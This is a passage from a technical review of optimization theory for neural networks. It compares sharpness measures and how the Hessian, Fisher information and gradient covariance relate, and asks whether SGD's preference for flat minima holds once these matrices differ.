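Jang, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *A Reparametrization-Invariant Sharpness Measure Based on Information Geometry*, use $F$ to measure the length of each training example's gradient:

$$\text{IGS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \nabla\ell_i^\top F^{\dagger}\,\nabla\ell_i = \text{tr}(F^\dagger C)$$

IGS stands for information-geometric sharpness, and $F^\dagger$ is the pseudoinverse of $F$. The pseudoinverse ignores the zero eigenvalues of $F$, which loses nothing here because no example's gradient has a component in the directions where $F$ is zero. $F$ and $C$ transform by the same rule under a change of parameters, so the trace stays the same.

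| Measure | Rescaling layers | Rescaling single neurons | Mixing coordinates in an attention head | Nonlinear change of variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative flatness, by layer | Same | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| Relative flatness, by neuron | Same | Same | Changes | Changes |
| Adaptive sharpness | Same | Same | Changes | Changes |
| Fisher–Rao norm | Same | Same | Same | Changes |
| IGS | Same | Same | Same | Same |

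However, IGS contains $C$ rather than $H$, so it compares the size of the gradients with the sensitivity of the predictions and does not measure curvature. In the one-weight logistic model from the first section, the curvature is the same for all three sets of labels, with $H = F = 0.0099$, but IGS is 0.01 when all the labels are ones, 1 with a single zero and 9.9 with ten zeros. IGS changes this much because it responds strongly to the mismatch between confidence and error rate.

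In large networks, the geometry can drop out completely. If the gradients of all the network's outputs on all the training inputs are linearly independent, which is possible only when there are more weights than outputs to fit, the formula simplifies to

$$\text{IGS} = \sum_i \left(\frac{1}{p_i} - 1\right)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the network gives to the label of example $i$. Two networks with the same probabilities on the training labels then have the same IGS, even if their loss landscapes look nothing alike. Jang and colleagues approximate $F$ when they use IGS as a training penalty, and an approximation can bring back some dependence on the weights.

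The better-supported reason to expect a link between IGS and generalization is that IGS resembles the Takeuchi information criterion (TIC), a classical estimate of the generalization gap. The TIC equals $\text{tr}(H^{-1}C)/N$, and replacing $H$ with $F$ gives IGS divided by $N$.

### When the Hessian already equals the Fisher information

Putting $H$ in place of $C$ brings curvature back but creates a different problem. In *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima*, Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta define "Riemannian sharpness" as

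$$S_R = \text{tr}(F^{-1}H)$$

When $H = F$, this trace only counts directions, as in the two-weight network, no matter how sharp the minimum is. The count is the number of weights $d$ or, if the pseudoinverse is used, the number of directions in which the predictions change. For the logistic model, $S_R$ is 1 for all three sets of labels and at every value of the weight.

The definition does not avoid this collapse. Ahmed and colleagues assume that $F$ is positive definite and that the training loss is zero at every minimum. With squared error, zero loss makes $H$ equal to $F$, so $S_R = d$ at every minimum. With cross-entropy, which they use, zero loss would require the model to assign probability 1 to every training label, but $F$ would then be zero and have no inverse. At minima where some error remains, $S_R$ can vary, but only because of the residual part of $H$, so it measures the size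 of that part relative to $F$ rather than sharpness.

Their invariance proof is correct when $F$ is invertible, and is then a special case of the result that Kristiadi and colleagues proved for any metric. But $F$ is never invertible in a network whose layers can be rescaled, so the proof does not cover the example from Dinh and colleagues that it was meant to answer.

In their experiments, Ahmed and colleagues use only the diagonals of the two matrices and add a damping constant to each diagonal entry of $F$. They note that the resulting score is not exactly invariant to rescaling layers and attribute this to the diagonal estimate. Damping is the more likely cause, because rescaling multiplies $H_{ii}$ and $F_{ii}$ by the same factor and so would not change their ratio without damping.

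The measured scores also follow the ordinary trace closely. On MNIST, raising the batch size from 32 to 512 raised $S_R$ from 388 to 71,656 and $\text{tr}(H)$ from 0.8 to 143.7. The ratio between them stayed between 485 and 499 at all three batch sizes, so $S_R$ was roughly $\text{tr}(H)$ divided by 0.002 each time. If $F$ had grown with $H$, $S_R$ would have stayed much the same. Heavy damping could make the divisor nearly constant, but the only damping value in the paper, $10^{-6}$, is too small to do so.

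These results therefore only weakly support the claim that $S_R$ tracks generalization where the ordinary trace does not. In one comparison where the two measures disagreed, the trace matched test accuracy better. On CIFAR-10, Adam had a lower $S_R$ than SGD (about 227,000 against 386,000) but a higher trace (1,158 against 826), and its test accuracy was slightly lower (79.4% against 80.3%).

The theory linking $S_R$ to SGD assumes that minibatch gradient noise has covariance $(\eta/B)F$. The covariance is actually $S/B$, which does not depend on the learning rate when the weights are fixed, so the assumption requires $S = \eta F$. Ahmed and colleagues report an error below 1% on MNIST for learning rates from 0.001 to 0.1. That would require the ratio of $S$ to $F$ to rise a hundredfold, in proportion to $\eta$, across separately trained networks, and they give no reason why it should.

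From this noise they derive a long-run density proportional to $\exp(-BL/\eta)$. Substituting it into their balance equation gives $F\,\nabla L = 2\nabla L$. This holds in every direction only if $F$ is twice the identity, which makes the noise isotropic. The probability of ending near a minimum is then proportional to $1/\sqrt{\det H}$. To bring in $F$, they multiply and divide this expression by $\det F$, but they acknowledge that the probability depends only on $H$. The result is the preference for wide minima under isotropic noise that Jastrzębski and colleagues had already described.

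Their generalization bound has the wrong direction for their conclusion. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of training set, they claim that

$$\text{generalization gap} \leq \sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\left(\frac{d^2/\sigma_0^2}{S_R\,\lambda_{\min}(F)} + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\right)}$$

where $\sigma_0^2$ is the variance of a prior distribution over weights and $\lambda_{\min}(F)$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $F$. Since $S_R$ is in the denominator, a sharper minimum has a smaller bound. The text says that the bound increases with $S_R$ and that flatter minima therefore generalize better, but the formula implies the opposite.

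### Which matrix Fisher SAM uses

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) tries to find flat minima directly. At each step, it moves the weights a distance $\gamma$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and uses this gradient to update the original weights. Fisher SAM, the method of Kim and colleagues, replaces the ball of radius $\gamma$ with the region $\epsilon^\top F\,\epsilon \leq \gamma^2$, which limits how much the predictions can change. The trial step becomes

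$$\epsilon = \gamma\,\frac{F^{-1}g}{\sqrt{g^\top F^{-1}g}}$$

This method would also suffer from the collapse if it used the exact $F$. At any minimum where $H = F$, a step to the edge of the region raises the loss by about $\frac{1}{2}\gamma^2$, so all such minima look equally sharp.

In practice, Kim and colleagues approximate $F$ in two steps. They first replace it with the average squared gradient of individual examples, using the actual labels. This is the diagonal of $C$, not of $F$. Because per-example gradients are inconvenient to compute, they then replace that average with the square of the minibatch's average gradient. For weight $j$, the expected value of this square is about $g_j^2 + S_{jj}/B$, the same quantity that Adam tracks. Where the mean gradient is zero, this expected value is about $C_{jj}/B$, so with batches of 128 it is 128 times smaller than the diagonal of $C$.

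The implementation reduces the effect of the matrix further. The experiments replace the inverse with $1/(1 + c f_j)$, where $f_j$ is the squared minibatch gradient for weight $j$ and $c$ is usually 1. A gradient of length 1 spread evenly over a million weights gives $f_j = 10^{-6}$, so the factor is 0.999999 and the region is almost the same ball that SAM uses.

Fisher SAM reached slightly higher accuracy than SAM in most tests, such as 97.89% against 97.56% for a wide 28-layer network on CIFAR-10. But Fisher SAM's radius was chosen by grid search, while SAM's was taken from an earlier paper. On CIFAR-10, the radius was 0.1 for Fisher SAM and 0.05 for SAM. The gain is therefore not good evidence that the Fisher information is the right way to measure distance.

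### Counting volume instead of curvature

The local learning coefficient needs neither an inverse nor a choice of metric. It comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many settings of the parameters give the same predictions. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of weights near a minimum whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the loss there. As $\epsilon$ shrinks to zero,

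$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\,(-\log\epsilon)^{m-1}$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient, $c$ is a constant and $m$ is a positive whole number called the multiplicity. When $m = 1$, the logarithm disappears. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes $\lambda$ as a measure of a network's effective complexity around a minimum. A lower $\lambda$ means more of the nearby settings have almost the same loss.

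Three losses with a single weight show what the exponent captures.

| Loss | Second derivative at the minimum | $V(\epsilon)$ | $V$ at $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$ | $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w^2$ | 2 | $2\epsilon^{1/2}$ | 0.0002 | 1/2 |
| $100w^2$ | 200 | $0.2\epsilon^{1/2}$ | 0.00002 | 1/2 |
| $w^4$ | 0 | $2\epsilon^{1/4}$ | 0.02 | 1/4 |

A hundredfold increase in curvature changes only the constant. The third loss has no curvature at its minimum, so its Hessian there is the same as that of a completely flat loss, for which $\lambda$ would be 0.

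In the two-weight network, the low-loss region near any solution is a strip whose width is proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, so $\lambda = 1/2$ for every $a$. More generally, a smooth, invertible change of variables multiplies small volumes by a finite, nonzero factor, which can change $c$ but not the exponent. None of the changes in the earlier table therefore affects the coefficient $\lambda$.

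The local learning coefficient $\lambda$ achieves this by discarding ordinary curvature. It equals $d/2$ at every minimum where $H$ is invertible. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) acknowledges that $\lambda$ cannot distinguish these minima, although the constant $c$ can. If the minima form a smooth surface and the loss curves upward in every direction away from it, $\lambda$ is half the number of independent directions away from the surface. This is half of $\text{tr}(F^\dagger H)$ when $H = F$. The coefficient provides information beyond that count only where the loss rises more slowly than a quadratic or where surfaces of minima cross.

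Nobody can measure $V(\epsilon)$ directly in a network with millions of weights, so researchers estimate $\lambda$ by sampling. They draw weights $\theta$ near the minimum $\theta_*$, with lower-loss settings more likely, and compute

$$\hat\lambda = N\beta\left(\mathbb{E}[L(\theta)] - L(\theta_*)\right)$$

where $\beta$ controls how strongly the sampling favours low loss and is usually $1/\log N$. In a quadratic bowl, each curved direction contributes $1/2$ regardless of its curvature, because the samples spread less in steeper directions.

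The sampler also needs a penalty that keeps it close to $\theta_*$. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) explains that the region has to be large enough to capture the basin but small enough to leave out neighbouring minima. Its size matters because the coefficient of a region is the smallest local coefficient of any point in it, as *Almost Bayesian* (2025) explains. The penalty normally uses ordinary distance between weights, so rescaling a network can change the estimate even though it cannot change $\lambda$.

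An alternative is to estimate the volume itself at a fixed tolerance. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) does this with a small number of samples, whereas estimators of $\lambda$ need many passes through the data. The method can also use the change in the network's predictions instead of the loss, so the network does not have to be at a minimum. The volume includes information about curvature that the exponent omits, but it depends on how the weights are parameterized.

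## How close the matrices are in trained networks

In theory, the gradient second moment $C$ can differ from the Hessian $H$ in both size and shape. Measurements in trained networks range from near equality to differences of about a factor of ten. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the examples, directions and loss functions researchers used.

### Comparing sizes

Xie and colleagues report the closest match. They trained a three-layer fully connected network on MNIST, wrote $C$ and $H$ in the eigenvector basis of $H$, and found a correlation as high as 0.999 between matching entries. On Avila, a tabular dataset, $C$ was about 1.004 times $H$.

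The correlation is weaker evidence for $C = H$ than it looks, because multiplying all of $C$ by a constant would not change it. It can also stay high when the relationship is curved. Zhang and colleagues found that $C$ grows as the 1.14th power of $H$ in a similar network. With that relationship and eigenvalues spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, the correlation would still be 0.999.

The comparison also covered only entries of $H$ between 0.0001 and 0.5. These entries are all eigenvalues, because $H$ is diagonal in the basis of its own eigenvectors. The comparison therefore leaves out the off-diagonal entries of $C$, which would show whether its eigenvectors differ from those of $H$. It also leaves out the negative eigenvalues of $H$, which $C$ cannot match because it has none. These omissions may explain why Xie and colleagues found that the relation roughly holds even in untrained networks,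 while Thomas and colleagues found $H$ poorly aligned with both $C$ and $F$ at the start of training.

Thomas and colleagues compared the whole matrices $H$, $F$ and $C$. They shrank images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN to 7-by-7 greyscale pixels so that the networks were small enough to compute all three exactly. They trained a logistic regression, two fully connected networks and two convolutional networks for 750,000 steps, on 5,000 to 50,000 images. They compared the matrices' sizes using their traces, and their shapes using the cosine between each pair, treating each matrix as one long vector. The cosines between all three matrices soon became very high. $F$ and $H$ had similar traces, but the trace of $C$ was larger.

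The traces of $F$ and $H$ agree partly by construction. With ReLU units, the diagonal of the residual is zero, so $H$ has the same trace as $F$ however large the residual's other entries are. The high cosine is better evidence that $F$ and $H$ are close.

Luo and Wang found the opposite order for $C$ and $H$ in their ResNet-56 classifier on CIFAR-10. The table gives the trace of $H$ divided by the trace of $S$, averaged over five runs per setting.

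| Batch size | $\eta = 0.08$ | $\eta = 0.2$ | $\eta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.4 | 8.1 | 9.9 |
| 200 | 3.1 | 8.3 | 11.8 |
| 500 | 6.6 | 8.3 | 10.1 |

These ratios call for caution because the traces are in the millions, which is too large for an average loss. In the first setting, $\text{tr}(S)$ is 9.5 million, and the learning rate had dropped to 0.0008 by the end of training. The formula $(\eta/4B)\,\text{tr}(S)$ then gives an excess loss of 19, but a classifier that assigns equal probability to all ten classes has a loss of 2.3. The software may have summed over the 50,000 training images instead of averaging. If it did so for both traces, the ratios are still correct.

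The other reason is that Luo and Wang measured these ratios with the Kullback–Leibler divergence as the loss, but say that the formulas with $\text{tr}(H)$ and $\text{tr}(S)$ roughly agree under log loss. When every image has a single label, the two losses are normally the same function, so it is unclear why the results should differ.

### Why C can be larger or smaller

In the one-weight logistic model, an example whose label has probability $p$ adds $(1-p)/p$ times as much to $C$ as to $F$. The same ratio holds for the traces of $C$ and $F$ in any two-class network with one output, because the squared gradient of the output multiplies both contributions. An example therefore adds more to the trace of $C$ than to that of $F$ exactly when the network misclassifies it.

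A network that has memorized its training labels makes no mistakes on them, so $C$ is smaller than $F$ on the training set. This fits Luo and Wang's result, since their network is large enough to memorize CIFAR-10. But if such a network is 99% confident on new images and wrong about a tenth of them, $C$ is about ten times $F$ on those images, even though the weights haven't changed.

Thomas and colleagues computed $C$ and $H$ on test images for the same set of networks. If their trace ratios also come from test images, confident mistakes would explain why $C$ was larger. One would expect the factor of 1.004 on Avila from a network whose confidence roughly matches its error rate.

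Thomas and colleagues also measured the distance between $F$ and $C$ on training data and found large gaps in some networks with low loss, which is consistent with their bound.

### Which directions match

The cosine between two matrices mostly reflects their largest eigenvalues. For example, $\text{diag}(100, 1, 0)$ and $\text{diag}(100, 0, 1)$ have a cosine of 0.9999, though they match in only one of the three directions. Studies that examine groups of directions separately find that noise and curvature match most closely in the directions with the largest eigenvalues.

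*Understanding the Subspace Stabilization of the Hessian and Gradient Covariance Matrix* compares the leading directions of $H$ and $S$ in a small fully connected network on MNIST and two small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. Its overlap score is 1 if two sets of directions span the same space and 0 if the spaces are perpendicular. The score was nearly 1 for the nine leading directions in all three networks.

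The number nine comes from the ten classes. $S$ splits into variation between the classes' mean gradients and variation within each class. The between-class part depends on ten vectors, each a class's mean gradient minus the overall mean. Weighted by class size, these vectors add up to zero, so they span a space of at most nine dimensions. The paper finds that this space nearly coincides with the leading space of both $S$ and $H$.

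Classes cannot explain all of the agreement, though. *Rethinking Bregman Divergences in Kronecker-Factored Optimizers* (2026) measures the overlap in a small transformer trained on SST-2-1k, a dataset of sentences labeled positive or negative.

| Attention weights | Five leading directions, step 100 | Five leading directions, step 1,000 | Directions 180–200, step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
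| Key | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.11 |
| Value | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.10 |

With two classes, the difference between class means supplies only one direction. One shared direction out of five would give an overlap of 0.2, so something else must align most of the other four. The two matrices have little in common further down the spectrum. This matters for methods that invert $C$, because inversion gives the most weight to the directions with the smallest eigenvalues.

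Zhang and colleagues tested alignment along the 100 leading directions of $H$ in a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. They rescaled the noise covariance $C$ so that its diagonal entries were 1, then measured the average size of the off-diagonal entries, which would be zero under perfect alignment. The average was 0.066, compared with about 0.2 when they rotated $C$ at random. They also used a more common test, which measures the size of $CH - HC$, a matrix that is zero when $C$ and $H$ share their eigenvectors. By this measure, $C$ was sometimes no better aligned with $H$ than a randomly rotated $C$. Zhang and colleagues point out that this test puts extra weight on mismatches between directions with very different curvature.

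### Noise follows squared curvature

Zhang and colleagues also derived a relation between noise and curvature that does not go through the Fisher information. They use an idea called activity–weight duality, which treats a change of example as a change of weights. Suppose a fully connected layer with weight matrix $W$ receives activations $a$ from one example and $a + \Delta a$ from a similar example of the same class. The smallest weight change that would make the first example produce the second one's output is

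$$\Delta W = \frac{(W\Delta a)\,a^\top}{\|a\|^2}$$

For a layer with a single weight of 2 and activations of 1 and 1.1, the outputs are 2 and 2.2, so the equivalent weight change is 0.2.

The second example's loss at $W$ is therefore the first example's loss at $W + \Delta W$. Let $h_i = \nabla^2\ell_i$ be the Hessian of the loss on example $i$ alone. The gradients of the two examples then differ by about $h_i$ times the weight change. Averaging the squares of these differences gives the noise along an eigenvector $v$ of $H$:

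$$v^\top S\,v \approx \frac{\sigma_w^2}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_i v^\top h_i^2\,v, \qquad v^\top H\,v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i v^\top h_i\,v$$

where $\sigma_w^2$ is the variance of the equivalent weight changes. So $H$ averages the curvature of individual examples, while the noise averages its square. This also solves the problem with units, since multiplying the loss by ten multiplies both sides of the first relation by a hundred.

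The derivation assumes that the paired examples have similar activations, which requires large batches. It also assumes that each example's gradient is small compared with its curvature times the size of the weights, which Zhang and colleagues expect late in training. Finally, it assumes that the equivalent weight changes are roughly uncorrelated between examples and equally variable in all directions. These assumptions do not require the model to reproduce the true distribution of labels or to fit every training example exactly.

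If no $h_i$ has a negative eigenvalue and none has an eigenvalue above $\kappa_{\max}$, the noise also satisfies

$$\frac{\sigma_w^2}{2}\,(v^\top H v)^2 \;\leq\; v^\top S\,v \;\leq\; \frac{\sigma_w^2\,\kappa_{\max}}{2}\,v^\top H v$$

Zhang and colleagues conclude that if noise grows as a power $\gamma$ of curvature, $\gamma$ must lie between 1 and 2.

Both extremes are easy to construct. Suppose the loss on each example curves in only one direction, either $v_1$ or $v_2$. If every example has the same curvature but ten times as many curve along $v_1$, then $H$ and the noise are both ten times as large along $v_1$, so $\gamma = 1$. If equal numbers of examples curve along each direction but those along $v_1$ have ten times the curvature, then $H$ is ten times as large along $v_1$ and the noise is a hundred times as large, so $\gamma = 2$.

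To measure $\gamma$, Zhang and colleagues computed both matrices for one fully connected layer of about 2,500 weights in each network. The table gives the range of average exponents for tasks with three, six and ten classes.

| Network and data | Cross-entropy | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 1.14–1.22 | 0.96–1.07 |
| Convolutional, MNIST | 1.31–1.38 | 0.98–1.03 |
| Fully connected, CIFAR-10 | 1.27–1.51 | 1.00–1.12 |
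| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 1.08–1.10 | 1.00–1.04 |

For squared error, noise is nearly proportional to curvature, though three of the average exponents fall slightly below the theoretical minimum of 1. For cross-entropy, noise grows faster than curvature. Zhang and colleagues describe the exponent as reaching about 1.4, a little below the highest value in the table. At 1.4, a direction with 100 times the curvature has about 630 times the noise.

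To find out why the two losses gave different results, they replaced the one dominant eigenvalue of each example's Hessian with the average across examples and recomputed both matrices. The results hardly changed for squared error, but for cross-entropy the exponent fell towards 1. So under cross-entropy, examples with high curvature tend to curve along the steep directions of $H$.

Zhang and colleagues leave the reason open, but the one-weight logistic model suggests part of it. If the model gives the correct label probability $1-\epsilon$, the example's curvature is about $\epsilon$ and its squared gradient is $\epsilon^2$. Examples about which the model is less certain therefore have both more curvature and disproportionately more noise. Under ordinary squared error, the GGN part of an example's curvature does not depend on its error. (Zhang and colleagues applied squared error to softmax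 probabilities, so this contrast is only approximate for their networks.)

The power law holds only within a single fully connected layer. Even in the convolutional networks, Zhang and colleagues measured a fully connected layer near the output. In a network with several hidden layers, the exponent fell towards the output, and the layers combined need not follow a single power law. They expect the relation between noise and squared curvature to extend to convolutional layers and transformers, with exponents that depend on the layer.

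### Two cases where C is proportional to H

For squared error, Mori, Ziyin and colleagues (2021), in *Power-law escape rate of SGD*, derived a proportional relation that fits the exponents near 1. The loss on one example is half its squared output error, so the squared error is $2\ell_i$. With $\nabla f_i$ as the gradient of the output,

$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i 2\ell_i\,\nabla f_i\nabla f_i^\top \;\approx\; 2L\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \nabla f_i\nabla f_i^\top \;=\; 2L\,F \;\approx\; 2L\,H$$

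The first approximation assumes that an example's loss is unrelated to its output gradient. Mori and colleagues call this decoupling, expect it in large networks, and report experiments that support it throughout training. The second approximation drops the residual because, in earlier measurements, it did not contribute to the large eigenvalues of $H$. Mori and colleagues also assume that the output gradients change little within a valley, so they can use $H$ at the minimum for the whole valley.

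Because of the factor $2L$, the relation between the matrices changes during training. If the loss falls from 1 to 0.01, $C$ goes from twice $H$ to a fiftieth of it. The two are equal only when the loss is $\frac{1}{2}$. Two researchers could therefore disagree about which matrix is larger just because they measured at different points in training.

Decoupling fails in the example from Kunstner and colleagues, in which a straight line is fitted to curved data. There $2L = 1.5$ and $H$ is the identity, so by the formula, both diagonal entries of $C$ should be 1.5. The entry for the intercept is 1.5, but the entry for the slope is 3.5, because the errors are largest where the output is most sensitive to the slope.

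Adding noise to the labels gives proportionality without decoupling. Suppose a network fits every target exactly, and at each step we add fresh random noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to the targets. The only output error left is the noise $\varepsilon$, so each example's gradient is $-\varepsilon\nabla f_i$. Averaging over the noise gives

$$C = S = \frac{\sigma^2}{N}\sum_i \nabla f_i\nabla f_i^\top = \sigma^2 F = \sigma^2 H$$

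where $H$ is the Hessian of the loss without the added noise. The last step is exact because the residual vanishes at a perfect fit. This extends the linear-regression result of Thomas and colleagues to any network with squared error, as long as the noise has the same variance for every example. It must also be fresh at each step. If the noisy targets are fixed and the network memorizes them, every gradient is zero and so is $C$.

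The counterpart in classification is to draw a new label from the network's own predictions at each step, which gives $F$ by definition.

### Replacing the Hessian with the GGN

Dropping the Hessian's residual term late in training is reasonable with squared error, because only that term shrinks with the output errors. With cross-entropy, both parts of the Hessian shrink, so the same argument doesn't apply.

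In a two-weight network with output $z = uv$, logistic loss and label 1, let $p$ be the probability the network gives the label. The off-diagonal entry is $p(1-p)z$ in the GGN and $-(1-p)$ in the residual, so the residual entry is $1/(pz)$ times the size of the GGN entry. This ratio is 22% at $p = 0.99$ and 11% at $p = 0.9999$, so reducing the error a hundredfold only halves it. The residual contributes nothing to the trace of $H$ because its diagonal is zero.

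Dauphin and colleagues tested whether the residual matters for methods that use second derivatives. One such method adds $\rho\|g\|$ to the loss, where $g$ is the gradient, so each update contains the product $Hg$. Without this penalty, a 50-layer ImageNet classifier reached 76.8% accuracy with either ReLU units or GELU units, a smooth alternative. Raising $\rho$ to 0.1 improved the GELU network but made the ReLU network worse.

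The difference could come from the second derivative of the activation function. It is nonzero for GELU, but standard software sets it to zero for ReLU, which removes the within-layer part of the residual. Dauphin and colleagues tested this by changing the second derivative that the software used without changing the outputs or first derivatives. Giving ReLU a smooth second derivative brought its accuracy close to GELU's, and setting GELU's second derivative to zero lowered its accuracy to about that of unmodified ReLU. This is strong evidence that the residual affects the method, because the two versions of each network differ in nothing else.

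In another experiment, penalizing the trace of the GGN, which leaves out the residual, improved ImageNet accuracy by 1.6 percentage points, while penalizing the trace of $H$ improved it little. The two penalties also used different random estimates of the trace, but doubling the number of samples for $H$ did not change the result. The gradient of the GGN penalty contains second derivatives of the network, so the updates still use some of the information in the residual. Dauphin and colleagues conclude that the residual is useful in the updates but harmful to penalize directly.

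*Error whitening* (2026) makes a related argument about optimizers. Researchers have repeatedly found that GGN steps work better than Newton's method, which uses $H$, and this would be odd if the GGN were only an approximation to $H$. The paper explains a GGN step as a Newton step on the network's outputs, projected onto the changes that small weight movements can produce.

### Conditions for each relation

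In the table, "exact" means that the relation follows from the definitions, and "approximate" means that its derivation needs assumptions that may fail.

| Condition | Relation | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Mean gradient is zero | $C = S$ | Exact |
| Squared error, or softmax with cross-entropy, at any weights | $F$ = GGN | Exact |
| Labels at each input follow the model's predicted probabilities | $H = F = C$ | Exact |
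| Squared error, every target fitted | $H = F$ and $C = 0$ | Exact |
| Squared error, every clean target fitted, fresh noise of variance $\sigma^2$ added to targets | $C = S = \sigma^2 H$ | Exact |
| Squared error, losses unrelated to output gradients, small residual | $C \approx 2L\,H$ | Approximate |
| Cross-entropy, one fully connected layer late in training | Leading directions nearly aligned, noise grows as a power of curvature from 1.08 to 1.51 | Measured |
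| Small trained image classifiers | $H$, $F$ and $C$ aligned overall, but $C$ differs in size | Measured |
| Small transformer, directions 180–200 | $H$ and the gradient covariance almost unrelated | Measured |
| Mean estimation with the model's variance fixed at 1 | $H = F$ = identity, $C$ = covariance of the data, so $C$ is unrelated to $H$ | Exact |

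## Whether training still prefers flat minima once the matrices are separated

Several mechanisms can make training favour flat minima, and most do not require the gradient second moment $C$ to equal the Hessian $H$. Some need only noise that is strong where the loss curves steeply, and one needs no noise. They also favour different kinds of flatness, so it matters whether a result concerns the largest eigenvalue of $H$, its trace or some other summary.

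### Leaving a minimum and settling around it

Two of the original claims come from the same formula. Suppose the weights start at the bottom of a quadratic bowl and receive noise with fixed covariance $\Sigma = (\eta/B)S$. Zhu and colleagues show that after time $t$ the loss has risen on average by

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\,\text{tr}\left(\left(I - e^{-2Ht}\right)\Sigma\right)$$

At short times the loss rises by about $\frac{t}{2}\text{tr}(H\Sigma)$, the paper's indicator of escape. At long times the exponential vanishes in every curved direction, so the rise levels off at a quarter of the total noise in those directions. Curvature affects how fast the loss reaches that level but does not change the level.

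The earlier example compared two valleys with equal gradient noise and curvatures of 1 and 100. The average loss ends up the same in both, but at first it rises a hundred times as fast in the sharper one.

The short-time claim, that SGD starts to leave a sharp minimum faster than it would with isotropic noise of the same size, therefore requires the noise to align with the curvature only in the steep directions. Noise and curvature match best in those directions, so the claim is safe. For a fixed amount of noise, the indicator is largest when all the noise lies along the top eigenvector of $H$, rather than when $C = H$.

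The claim that the long-run average loss reveals a minimum's width fails because that average depends on $\text{tr}(S)$, where $S$ is the covariance of the gradient noise. The average could still rank minima by width if $S = kH$, where $H$ is the Hessian, with the same $k$ at every minimum, but nothing guarantees that $k$ is the same. Under squared error, $k$ is roughly twice the loss, so it changes during training.

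### How long SGD stays in a valley

The escape time of Xie and colleagues depends on the noise at the minimum and at the pass out of the valley, and their proof sets $C = H$ only in its last step. Suppose instead that the gradient variance in the escape direction is $k\kappa^\gamma$ where the curvature has size $\kappa$. In one dimension the escape time becomes

$$\tau = 2\pi\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_a^{\gamma-1}}{\kappa_b^{\gamma+1}}}\;\exp\left[\frac{2B\,\Delta L}{\eta k}\left(\frac{s}{\kappa_a^{\gamma}} + \frac{1-s}{\kappa_b^{\gamma}}\right)\right]$$

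Setting $\gamma = k = 1$ recovers the original formula, and $\gamma = 0$ gives constant noise. For any positive $\gamma$, a sharper valley has a smaller exponent, so SGD still leaves it sooner when noise is weak. The table shows the size of this preference for the earlier example, with curvatures of 50 and 10, a barrier of 0.1, $\eta = 0.1$, $B = 100$, equal passes and $s$ near 1.

| Gradient variance at curvature $\kappa$ | Exponent, sharp valley | Exponent, flat valley | Time in flat valley divided by time in sharp valley |
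|---|---|---|---|
| $\kappa$ (that is, $C = H$) | 4 | 20 | 9 million |
| $\kappa^{1.4}$ | 0.8 | 8 | 900 |
| $0.21\,\kappa^{1.4}$ | 4 | 38 | $4 \times 10^{14}$ |
| $\kappa/10$ | 40 | 200 | $3 \times 10^{69}$ |
| 50 everywhere | 4 | 4 | 2.2 |

Several of these exponents are too small for the weak-noise theory to be accurate, but the pattern is still clear. The second and third rows use the same power law, yet they differ by more than eleven orders of magnitude only because the constant in front is different. Numbers from this formula are therefore unreliable unless the noise has been measured.

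The evidence for the direction of the effect also has a gap. The power law that Zhang and colleagues measured compares different directions at one minimum, whereas the escape argument compares different minima. Noise could be larger in the more sharply curved directions at each minimum without being larger at sharper minima.

The noise can also change with the loss as the weights climb out. Mori and colleagues include this for squared error, using $C \approx 2LH$, and find that the escape time grows as a power of a ratio:

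$$\tau \propto \left(\frac{L_b}{L_a}\right)^{B/(\eta\kappa_a) + 1 - n/2}$$

Here $L_a$ and $L_b$ are the losses at the minimum and the pass, and $n$ is the number of large Hessian eigenvalues at the minimum. With $n = 2$ and the same $\eta$ and $B$, the powers are 20 for the sharp valley and 100 for the flat one. If the loss is 0.1 at the minimum and 0.2 at the pass, the factors are about $10^6$ and $10^{30}$, so SGD still stays in flat valleys much longer.

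The valley's depth now matters as well as the height of the barrier. If the losses at the bottom of the valley and the top of the barrier are 0.01 and 0.11 instead, the barrier is still 0.1, but the sharp valley's factor rises to about $7 \times 10^{20}$. The power becomes negative, and the valley unstable, when the number of steep directions $n$ exceeds 42 for the sharp valley or 202 for the flat one.

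### Minima where SGD cannot settle

When a network fits every target exactly, $C$ is zero but $H$ generally is not, so $C = H$ fails. One of the strongest results about flatness still applies in this case. A small displacement from the minimum creates output errors, which create gradient noise, which displaces the weights further. If the loss curves steeply enough, the displacement grows at every step.

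Wu, Wang and Su (2022), in *The alignment property of SGD noise*, turn this into a limit on curvature for squared error. They call a minimum with zero loss linearly stable if SGD on the quadratic approximation keeps the expected loss below a fixed multiple of its starting value. Their condition on the noise uses an alignment factor:

$$\mu = \frac{\text{tr}(SF)}{2L\,\|F\|_F^2}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the Frobenius norm. The factor is 1 if $S = 2LF$, but it can be positive without any such relation. In the quadratic approximation $F = H$, and the noise alone contributes $\frac{\eta^2}{2B}\text{tr}(HS)$ to the expected loss after one step. If $\mu$ never falls below $\mu_0$, then

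$$\mathbb{E}[L_{t+1}] \;\geq\; \frac{\eta^2\mu_0}{B}\,\|H\|_F^2\;\mathbb{E}[L_t]$$

The loss can stay bounded only if the multiplier is at most 1, which means

$$\|H\|_F \leq \frac{1}{\eta}\sqrt{\frac{B}{\mu_0}}$$

Smaller batches and larger learning rates therefore rule out more sharp minima.

This bound ignores the part of each step that comes from the full gradient. In a simple case we can include it. Suppose $H$ has $n$ equal nonzero eigenvalues $h$ and $S = 2LH$. Each step then multiplies the expected loss by $(1-\eta h)^2 + \eta^2 n h^2/B$, so the exact condition is

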